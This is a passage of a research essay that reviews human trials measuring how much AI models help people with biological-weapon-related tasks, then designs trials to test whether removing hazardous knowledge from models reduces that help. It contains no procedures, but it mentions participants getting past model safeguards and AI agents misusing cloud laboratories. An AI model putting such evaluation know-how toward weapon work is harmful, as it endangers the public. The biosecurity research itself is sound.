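The models in this study kept their normal safeguards, but 89.6% of participants who had a model gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Language models judged this from participants' written comments, so the figure measures how rarely people reported difficulty, not how often a model refused.

### Earlier trials and company trials

Earlier trials were smaller than Active Site's, and most ended with a written plan that nobody carried out. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research institute RAND had small teams plan a fictional attack. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) tested biologists and students with GPT-4. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran an early laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory,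 reported in *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*. Anthropic has run a series of trials and published the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36, in teams of three | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference |
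| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs | Answer questions on creating a biological threat | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy; not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students | The same | 0.25 points higher; not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Make bacteria produce a human protein | Slightly better; not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8–10 per arm | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 63% against 25%, a ratio of 2.5 |
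| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Biologists with PhDs | Write a protocol for reconstructing a virus | A ratio of 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 biologists with PhDs | Write a virology protocol | 0.64 against 0.37, a ratio of 1.7 |

The trials differ in too many ways besides the models used to establish that uplift grows as models improve, though the table seems to show that pattern. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals. Anthropic graded plans, which assisted participants could draft largely with a model's help. Its biologists also started from a higher baseline than its novices, which left less room for a large ratio. The groups were so small that a few unusually good or bad participants could change the average.

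Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two trials in biology, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. In the virology trial, graders also counted critical failures, or serious mistakes. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, people averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

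An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists 11.6 critical failures for the internet-only group. It also lists 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where the summary has 6.6, so its numbers may not be exact. If 11.6 is right, the uplift is larger when measured by critical failures than by score. Biologists without a model made 2.7 times as many critical failures as those with Mythos Preview, while the ratio of their scores was only 1.7.

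A removal trial would compare people using an intact model with people using a version that had the hazardous knowledge removed. In a similar comparison of two different models, users of Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than users of its predecessor. That gap could be due to a real difference between the models or to chance differences between the people. A removal trial would face the same uncertainty if removal had an effect of that size.

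Anthropic's later assessments use other evidence besides trials. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It judged the model to be below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. The institute tested the feasibility of such protocols in a laboratory. This measures the quality of the instructions more realistically than an expert's grade does, but it doesn't show that the non-experts could have followed them.

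Human trials in chemistry and cybersecurity are scarcer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one of each. In one, pairs of people with little or moderate training spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, with or without Llama 3. In the other, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a different one with Llama 3 as well. Neither trial found significant uplift. Everyone in the hacking trial used the model second, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from practice, fatigue or a difference in difficulty between the challenges. Models have improved so much since 2024, especially at hacking, that these results are weak evidence about current ones.

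### Why desk and bench results disagree

Zhang and colleagues' novices and Active Site's used models of the same generation, yet the uplift ratio was about 3.5 in one study and about 1.4 in the other. Part of the gap comes from how the studies measured it, because so many people succeeded at Active Site's cell-culture task without a model that the ratio there could not have exceeded about 1.8. On the odds-ratio scale that Zhang and colleagues used, the cell-culture result is

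$$\frac{53/24}{42/34} \approx 1.8,$$

where 53 people succeeded and 24 failed with models, and 42 succeeded and 34 failed without. This is still far below 4.16. A high baseline also can't explain the results for DNA assembly, where fewer than a fifth of the control arm succeeded and models brought no visible gain.

A bigger difference is what participants had to produce. In a written trial, participants can submit a model's output as their answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, and concluded that these answers often included text from the models. In a laboratory, participants still have to understand the model's output and carry it out without spoiling the work. The Active Site trial includes these steps, which written trials leave out.

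Experts also write the test questions, using the correct technical terms and including the relevant details, whereas Active Site's novices had to work out for themselves what to ask and whether to believe the reply. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that for DNA assembly the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials. A specialist might have noticed these errors. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the transcripts, supports the view that wrong advice held participants back, as well as a lack of hands-on skill.

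Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped them.

The novices may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images didn't succeed significantly more often at cell culture. More training for the novices might have increased the uplift, but more use of the models alone probably wouldn't have.

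A written trial estimates how much a model improves a user's plan, and a bench trial estimates how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work. If users fail at the bench because they lack manual skill, removing knowledge from the model will change little, because the intact model wasn't helping with that step. If they fail because the model gives wrong advice, newer models that make fewer mistakes could provide more uplift, and removal could then make a larger difference.

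### Novices or trained biologists

One objection to these trials is that novices are the wrong people to study. A person who has never worked in a laboratory is unlikely to make a biological weapon even with a model. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and catch a model's mistakes. That person may also be much closer to succeeding, so a small gain for them could matter more than a large one for a beginner.

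There is little evidence on whether experts or novices benefit more from a model. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained 0.88 points for accuracy and students gained 0.25, but the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. The difference could come from refusals as much as from expertise. In the Active Site trial's cell culture work, models helped participants with more biology experience no more than those with less, but all of them were novices, so the range of experience was narrow.

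MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, explains that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. The company has therefore shifted its attention to whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

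The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Zhang and colleagues argue that specialist knowledge has been one of the main barriers to biological weapons, and that a model which supplies it increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Trials with novices test whether that barrier is falling. Experts who can already do the task with a search engine would show little uplift. However, the biologists in Anthropic's virology trial averaged only 0.37 without a model, so their task left plenty of room for improvement.

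Novices are also an obvious group in which to look for an effect of knowledge removal. A virologist already knows much of what a developer would remove and can look up or work out the rest, so a reduced model might help a virologist nearly as much as the intact one. A novice lacks that knowledge and may not know what to search for. Experts could therefore have a larger uplift $D$ than novices but a smaller removal effect $R$. Testing this would require participants from both groups, preferably working in a laboratory. No published laboratory trial appears to have studied trained biologists.

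## Which steps of a user's task depend on knowledge in the weights

A model helps a user with a long task in several ways, and removing hazardous knowledge should weaken only some of them. The effect of removal therefore depends on where users get stuck. Removal could make a large difference if most users get stuck at a step where the intact model would have recalled a fact for them, but it will make almost no difference if they fail because they can't handle the equipment.

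### Kinds of help

The table shows how removal should affect each kind of help if it works as intended. No trial has measured these effects.

| Kind of help | What the model draws on | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a stored fact | Knowledge in the weights | Large, if the fact was in the removed text |
| Finding and summarising sources | Search tools, reading ability, enough vocabulary to search | Small to moderate |
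| Reasoning about a particular problem | Details from the user, background science, general reasoning | Small, unless removal damages nearby science |
| Troubleshooting | Knowledge of how procedures fail, plus reasoning | Large for failures peculiar to the removed subject, small for ordinary ones |
| Encouragement to begin | Fluent conversation and readiness to help | None |

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering training data works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not on propensities such as toxicity or readiness to comply with harmful requests. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to explain why filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to attack. If it is right, stored facts should be the easiest to remove, but removing them won't reduce encouragement, because a model can suggest that a beginner's project is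 feasible without knowing any virology.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, a larger share of participants with model access started tasks, but Hong and colleagues found that both groups reported similar frustration and effort. The extra starts may therefore have come more from quick answers about what to do first than from better morale, and removing hazardous knowledge from the model could take away some of those answers.

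Troubleshooting is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists at it, and SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that outperformed every expert in its comparison. But much of this ability isn't specific to dangerous work. One of SecureBio's tests covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, knowledge a developer would want to keep. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures but had more mixed results on tasks that called for creativity. Well-documented procedures appear in a lot of harmless text, so a precise filter would preserve most of the help with them.

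### Wrong advice in the Active Site trial

When Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial, they assumed that models would raise the success rate on the DNA assembly task from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain they expected for any task in the core sequence. In the trial, the model arm did slightly worse on this task than the control arm.

Finding out why required reading many conversations, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the problem of how to search hundreds of pages for the places where a model gave wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published an analysis of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, a step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The researchers expected models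 to handle this step well if participants gave them enough context.

According to the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people in the model arm who requested any materials had requested the correct ones, though many of them had requested other pieces as well. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, which made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt and found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces and four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

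The success rate for the whole model arm is the product of three fractions:

$$\frac{60}{77}\times\frac{29}{60}\times\frac{12}{29} = \frac{12}{77} \approx 15.6\%.$$

About 78% of the arm requested materials, 48% of those people made both choices correctly, and 41% of that group succeeded in the laboratory. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had still succeeded, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the arm, compared with 18.4% of the control arm.

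The 32% is probably too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed there anyway. Some of the wrong choices may also not have come from a model. The counts cover only the model arm, so they don't show whether people relying on search chose any better. Even so, they show that the original records overstated the role of manual skill in the failures.

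Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models also did much worse with poorly written prompts, which novices often write. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes their conclusion that the 2025 models gave less help than a current model could. A repeat of the trial might find more uplift, although nobody has yet shown that better advice would help more novices complete the laboratory work.

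Removal might not eliminate much of that extra uplift. The participants already had the DNA sequences. They needed a model that could compare them and knew how common assembly methods work, which is ordinary molecular biology. A reduced model should keep that ability unless removal has damaged nearby subjects, as it did in several of the unlearning experiments. If uplift $D$ grows mainly because models reason better, the removal effect $R$ may not keep pace, in which case the share of uplift removed, $R/D$, would fall.

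### Decisions that the user cannot check

Bad advice does the most damage when the user can't tell that it is bad. Suppose that a user asks the model first. Let $a$ be the probability that its advice is right, $c$ the probability that the user notices wrong advice and turns to a search engine instead, and $s$ the probability that searching then gives the right answer. The user makes the right choice with probability

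$$p = a + (1-a)\,c\,s.$$

If the user can't check the advice at all, $c = 0$ and $p = a$. Assuming that someone without a model also finds the answer with probability $s$, the uplift at that step is $a - s$. The uplift is zero when the model is as reliable as a search, and a less reliable model lowers the user's chances.

Suppose that removal lowers $a$ from 80% to 30% and that $s$ is 40%. If a user can't check the model's answers, their success rate falls from 80% to 30%, which is below the 40% they would get from search alone. If they notice every mistake, it falls from 88% to 58%, which is still above 40%. Lost knowledge therefore matters most for decisions the user can't check.

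Feedback from an experiment may not be enough of a check. The Active Site team returned sequencing results within a day and allowed unlimited attempts, yet 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. A failed experiment shows that something is wrong but not which choice caused it. A specialist is more likely to recognise wrong advice (a higher $c$), so they would lose less from removal at the same decision.

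Two reduced models with the same benchmark score could have quite different removal effects if they fail in different ways. If a model replies that it doesn't know, the user will go and search, as if $c$ were close to 1. If it invents a plausible answer, a novice may follow it for weeks. Invented answers would hinder an attacker more, but they would also mislead a student with a legitimate question.

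### A reduced model with web search

The most serious objection to knowledge removal is that a model with a search tool can retrieve the removed information. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. If a search tool can supply the same text, removal may change little for the user.

*Deep Ignorance* gives the standard reply in a footnote. Where such a search is possible, the model probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the search tool without the model. In terms of the chance of getting a step right, the reply assumes that

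$$p(\text{reduced model with search}) \approx p(\text{person with search}).$$

This is plausible for a fact that a simple query would find. It is much less plausible when the user has to find, understand and combine several sources, because people who have access to sources may not be able to use them. Zhang and colleagues' internet-only novices had hours to search on some problem sets, but their adjusted accuracy overall was only about 5%. Fewer than a fifth of the participants in Active Site's control arm completed the DNA assembly task.

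Models can do some of this work quickly. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which models with tools for searching and reading papers researched a harmless question about a technique used to diagnose infections. The models that answered took 3 to 27 minutes. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the two best answers 85%. Both came from models with public weights, and one of them took under four minutes and cost five cents. Another model scored 75%, partly because it missed inconsistencies in one of its sources.

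This was one question with one grader, and nobody had removed any knowledge from the models. They may have searched well because they already knew the technical terms and which claims to doubt. A model without that knowledge might not know what to search for, at least until it learned the terms from its first results. The open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* didn't test whether filtered models can find the right papers or reconcile conflicting ones, because the researchers supplied the abstract.

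People with a model may also search the web less. In Active Site's study, participants with a model made fewer internet searches than the control group, although both groups had the same web access. Someone who trusts a model whose hazardous knowledge has been removed could therefore miss a page that a person without a model would have found.

The reply holds for facts that are easy to find, but it is doubtful for scattered ones, because a reduced model with search could still give a novice considerable uplift with those. If it does, tests of the reduced model without search would overstate how much removal protects against anyone who can attach a search tool, including everyone who downloads the weights.

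### Facts that are hard to find

Removal should matter most for facts that the intact model knows but that neither the user nor a reduced model can easily find. Some facts are hard to find because hardly anyone has written them down. The intact model probably never learned those, so removal wouldn't reduce the help it gives with them.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) discuss tacit knowledge, which is close to this boundary. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people find hard to put into words. They call it "weak" when an expert could write it down, or already has, but it remains unstated or hard to find in practice. A model that has read thousands of papers might have picked up advice that appears only in passing in a few of them, which a novice searching in everyday words would be unlikely to find.

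A model with the knowledge removed might still find such advice through search if the papers are openly available. Removal should last longer when the information was in the training data but isn't on the open web, such as information from books or paywalled papers. Nobody seems to have measured how much hazardous knowledge is of this kind. If there is little, a model with search would keep most of its uplift even after perfect filtering.

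### Manual skill

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model should matter least for the steps users carry out by hand. A model can describe how to handle a pipette, but the user has to practise, and the model would describe it just as well after the removal.

Jia and colleagues argue that laboratory inexperience is a weaker barrier than many people assume, because "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol in order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

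They support the claim about basic skills by citing how many people have acquired them, including some 131,500 people who received US degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of those people had teachers, so the number is weak evidence about a novice working alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its control arm had no teacher. About 55% of that arm succeeded at cell culture, a task that people often expect to depend on learning from a mentor. Hong and colleagues describe this result as much higher than anticipated, although the pilot figures they used to plan the trial included a 53% success rate for the task.

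These novices worked in a laboratory that somebody else had set up, and they did the tasks separately, not as one project. The trial therefore supports the claim that people can learn basic techniques in weeks, but it doesn't show that they could set up a laboratory and manage a whole project.

Manual skill can hide a removal effect even when removal has worked. Let $h$ be the probability that a user succeeds at the hands-on work, the same in every arm, and let $K$ be the probability of getting everything else right. Then $Y = hK$, and

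$$R = h\,(K_{\text{intact}} - K_{\text{reduced}}).$$

If $h$ is small, the removal effect $R$ is also small, however much knowledge the developer has removed. But the share $R/D$ doesn't depend on $h$, because manual failure reduces the uplift $D$ and the removal effect by the same factor.

Removal would therefore prevent more successes if someone or something else did the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues, as quoted by Turner, suggest that if manual skill is an insurmountable barrier, the field should worry more about insiders and about AI agents misusing contract or cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Developers have begun to test models on related work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms.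 Such automation would raise $h$ for people with no laboratory experience.

### Predictions for a generic task

The table gives invented figures for a five-step task to show how these effects combine. Each figure is the probability that someone who reaches a step completes it. Everyone can search the web, and so can the reduced model.

| Step | Internet only | Intact model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
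| Start the task | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Find and understand the background | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| Make a choice that depends on a hard-to-find fact | 30% | 70% | 35% |
| Carry out the work by hand | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Diagnose a failure and correct it | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Whole task (product of the steps) | 4.2% | 19.8% | 8.7% |

Here $D$ is 15.6 points and $R$ is 11.1 points, so removal eliminates 71% of the uplift. Most of this reduction comes from the third step. If the reduced model could find the missing fact by searching, and its users chose correctly 65% of the time instead of 35%, they would complete the task 16.2% of the time and removal would eliminate only about 24% of the uplift. If 5% of people succeeded at the manual work instead of 50%, removal would still eliminate 71% of the uplift, but $R$ would fall from 11.1 points to 1.1, too small for an ordinary-sized trial to detect.

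A trial that recorded each step could check whether people start the task equally often with the intact model and the reduced one. They should, because a beginner's first questions seldom need specialised knowledge. A gap at this step would suggest that removal had damaged the model's general usefulness or made it refuse requests.

The gap between users of the full model and users of the reduced model should be largest at the choice that depends on the missing fact. It should be wider for novices than for specialists, who can check the advice. If the researchers give everyone the fact, the gap should nearly vanish. If it doesn't, the reduced model has also lost some ability to reason about the subject. Giving the reduced model a search tool should narrow the gap if the retrieval objection is right and leave it unchanged if the reply to that objection is right.

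At the last step, the reduced model should be much worse than the original at helping with failures specific to the removed subject, but only slightly worse with common ones such as contamination. If it did badly on both, it would have lost ordinary biology knowledge too.

People with the reduced model should do as well at the manual step as people with the intact model, but comparing only those who reach that step can bias the result. Fewer people with the reduced model will reach it, and those who do will tend to be more able. They might do better at the manual work than people with the intact model, which would make it look as if removal had improved their skill. Comparing everyone assigned to each arm avoids this bias but can't isolate the manual step. To isolate it, researchers would have to give every participant the correct choice before the manual work begins.

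## A trial that compares the model before and after removal

Testing these predictions would take a trial in which some participants use a model with hazardous knowledge removed. No published human study appears to include such a group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The controlled studies it describes compare people who have access to a model with people who don't.

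A developer could have run a removal trial without announcing it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, software and other fields. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons.

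### Three arms and the models' own scores

The simplest removal trial adds a third arm to the usual two. Participants in the first arm have only web search, those in the second have web search and the intact model, and those in the third have web search and the model after removal.

| Comparison | What it measures | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model against internet only | Uplift before removal, $D$ | Whether removal changes it |
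| Intact model against reduced model | Removal effect, $R$ | Whether the reduced model still gives uplift |
| Reduced model against internet only | Remaining uplift, $D - R$ | Whether removal deserves the credit for a low figure |

A developer deciding whether to release the reduced model mainly needs to know the remaining uplift. But if the trial had no arm using the intact model, a low figure could mean that the model was never much use for the task. Without the internet-only arm, the trial could show a large removal effect but not reveal that the reduced model still helps people far more than a search engine does.

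Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies also have the model attempt the task alone, to reveal cases where people just pass on its output. In a removal trial, the models from before and after removal should both do this. These runs need no participants, so researchers can repeat them many times at little cost. A language model can't carry out a laboratory task by itself, so experts could grade its written plan instead.

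The unaided scores help to explain the result. If $A$ is a model's score when it works alone, the share of its lost ability that reaches users is

$$\frac{Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{reduced})}{A(\text{intact}) - A(\text{reduced})}.$$

Suppose removal lowers the model's own score from 60% to 30% but its users' success rate only from 40% to 34%. The drop in users' success is then 20% of the drop in the model's score (6 points out of 30). If the intact model gave its users a large uplift, they were probably making good use of it, and users of the reduced model must have found most of the missing help elsewhere. If the intact model gave little uplift, its users may never have drawn out the knowledge that was later removed.

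If users do worse after the removal but the model's own score hasn't changed, the cause is probably something other than missing knowledge, such as a tendency to refuse or a loss of conversational ability.

### Two versions that differ only in knowledge

Hong and colleagues couldn't hide from participants whether they had a model. A removal trial can partly solve this problem by using the reduced model as a placebo for the intact one. Participants in both model arms would use the same interface without knowing which version they had. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees named expectations as a threat to uplift studies, since people may work differently if they think they have the better tool. Participants in the internet-only arm would still know their assignment, so expectations could still bias the trial's estimate of uplift more than its estimate of the removal effect.

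Researchers can check the blinding by asking participants to guess which version they have. They should ask early, because by the end, participants who succeeded will tend to guess that they had the intact model, and a correct guess will be weak evidence that the blinding failed.

Both versions should also refuse equally often. Some unlearning methods mainly make a model refuse, as Ronchetti found with his own, and a trial would then count refusals as missing knowledge. Giving both versions the same further training after the removal would solve this. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does so in its benchmark tests of a method that moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can delete. The organisers of a human trial could go further and train both versions not to refuse anything in the trial's tasks, then check the refusal rates before recruiting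 anyone.

That design isolates the effect of removing the knowledge. A developer who plans to release a model that has had knowledge removed and is also trained to refuse hazardous requests might want to know the combined effect of the two measures. That would take four arms, with the original model and the model after removal each tested with and without refusals.

Both versions of the model must also have the same search tools. If only one version can open web pages, the trial can't separate the effect of removal from the effect of search. The tools should be the ones real users would have, since tests without search may overstate the protection.

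Neither version should change during the trial. In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the companies released them. That was reasonable for a study of the best available help, but it would spoil a comparison of two versions of one model. Paskov and colleagues report that trials of AI have a specific problem, which is that models and safety filters can change, and they list fixed snapshots of models as a solution. Researchers can guarantee a fixed snapshot if they hold the model's weights, but if they rent access, they depend on the company to provide one.

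Participants also need practice using AI models. Someone who can't get useful answers from the intact model will lose little when the knowledge is removed, so a trial with unskilled users could make removal look ineffective. Hong and colleagues, who gave participants a single four-hour course, suggest that future trials train people more often. In a removal trial, the practice should use a different model or an unrelated subject, so that participants don't learn what the missing knowledge looks like.

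*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial AI after hours or share information with one another, and that bonuses give them a reason to. People with the reduced model may be especially tempted, because an ordinary chatbot could supply what theirs lacks. If a share $q$ of them get the intact model's full help this way, the trial will measure a reduction in help of $(1-q)R$ instead of the true reduction $R$. To keep the same statistical power, the sample must then be about $1/(1-q)^2$ times as large, which is a 23% increase for $q = 10\%$.

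Finally, each participant should do some harmless tasks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* found that removal left general ability largely intact and that the losses were mostly in subjects close to the target. The harmless tasks should therefore include both ordinary biology and unrelated work, such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. If people with the reduced model do 10 points worse on the target tasks, 8 points worse on ordinary biology and no worse on spreadsheets, the method has removed knowledge from the whole field instead of only the hazardous part.

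### METR's comparison of two models

The closest precedent compares two different models. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a speed-up of

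$$\frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8.$$

The same measure would suit a removal trial. If people with the intact model took 4.4 hours to match what people with the reduced model achieved in eight, removal would have added 3.6 hours to the work. Measuring time also counts partial progress. But slowing users down is less reassuring than making them fail, because an attacker with no deadline could accept working at little more than half the speed.

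The pilot shows that researchers can hold the task constant and vary only the model. It compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which differ in far more than their knowledge of one subject, so it doesn't show how small a difference such a trial could detect between two versions of the same model. Because the pilot also had no group working without AI, it couldn't measure how much uplift either model gave.

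Leaving out that group makes recruitment easier. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of software developers declined to join a METR study because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate AI's benefit. Partly for this reason, an online post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor.

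A removal trial needs an internet-only arm to measure the uplift that remains after removal. Active Site accepted only people who agreed to random assignment. This keeps the arms comparable, but the volunteers may be less attached to AI than the people whose behaviour matters. This difference is probably smaller for novices in a laboratory than for programmers who use AI all day.

### How many people the trial needs

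For success rates, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates in the two arms. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the researchers accept. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.96$. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, $z_{1-\beta} = 0.84$. The square of their sum is 7.85.

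Active Site's cell-culture task provides realistic numbers. Detecting its difference of 68.8% against 55.3% would take

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2147 + 0.2472)}{0.135^2} \approx 199$$

people per arm. Suppose that removal halves this gain, so that 62.05% succeed with the reduced model. Detecting the difference between the two versions then takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2147 + 0.2355)}{0.0675^2} \approx 775.$$

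The difference is half as large, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the trial needs almost four times as many people. Three arms of 775 come to 2,325 participants, about 15 times as many as Active Site had. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

Even a trial of that size would give only a rough estimate of the share of uplift removed. If the true share were 50%, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 81%, using a standard approximation. The trial could show that removal reduces uplift, but not whether it eliminates a quarter of it or three-quarters.

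Showing that the reduced model is safe is harder still, because researchers then have to establish that a difference is small. An ordinary significance test can't do this. It only checks whether the data contradict the assumption of no difference, and data from a small trial rarely do. Suppose the reduced model still gives half of the original uplift, 62.05% against 55.3% for a search engine. A trial with 76 people per arm would detect this difference only about 14% of the time. The rest of the time, the researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the reduced model and a search engine.

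Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence testing. The researchers choose in advance the largest uplift they would accept, called the margin $\delta$, and try to rule out anything larger. A full equivalence test also rules out a large difference in the other direction. For safety, only the upper side matters, and the test succeeds if

$$\hat{d} + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \delta,$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the measured difference between the reduced-model and internet-only arms, SE is its standard error, and 1.645 is the $z$ value for a one-sided test at 5%. Now a small sample counts against the claim of safety, because it makes the standard error large. With 76 people per arm and exactly the same success rate in both, the left side would still be about 13 points, nearly the whole uplift of the intact model.

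If the reduced model truly adds nothing, the number needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.553 \times 0.447}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}220$$

for a margin of 5 points. The margin here is only an example, and a real one should depend on the harm that each extra success could cause.

| Aim | True success rates | Power | People per arm |
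|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the intact model's uplift | 68.8% and 55.3% | 80% | 199 |
| Detect removal of half that uplift | 68.8% and 62.05% | 80% | 775 |
| Rule out more than 5 points of remaining uplift | 55.3% and 55.3% | 80% | 1,220 |
| The same | 55.3% and 55.3% | 95% | 2,140 |
| The same, if 2 points really remain | 57.3% and 55.3% | 80% | 3,380 |

Vaccaro and colleagues advise 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm. That advice fits the ordinary tests for uplift. In an equivalence test, however, low power makes researchers more likely to fail to confirm that a safe model is safe, while the 5% significance level limits how often they pass a dangerous one. A cautious developer should therefore lower the significance level before raising power.

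All these numbers depend on guesses about success rates, which can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete their core sequence, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

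### The intact model has to help first

A removal trial can only work if the intact model gives users measurable uplift over a search engine. Otherwise, the arms using the original and modified models will look alike whether the method deleted all of the hazardous knowledge or none of it. Drug researchers face the same problem when they compare two treatments without knowing that either works in their trial. They call a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one assay sensitivity.

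The most convenient models for such a trial may be too weak to show an effect of removal. EleutherAI has published the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, so any researcher could test them with participants now. But they are small, and even the unfiltered one has little knowledge of biology. Active Site's participants had access to the best models of mid-2025 and still showed no clear gain on most tasks. A novice with a search engine might well outperform one who relied on the small unfiltered model. The trial would then find a removal effect near zero because the unfiltered model gave little help to begin with.

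The trial could instead bar all participants from using the web. The small model might then help them do better than they would from memory alone, and the trial could show whether removing the knowledge affects what people achieve. But it would not measure the effect under normal conditions, since nearly all real users have web access.

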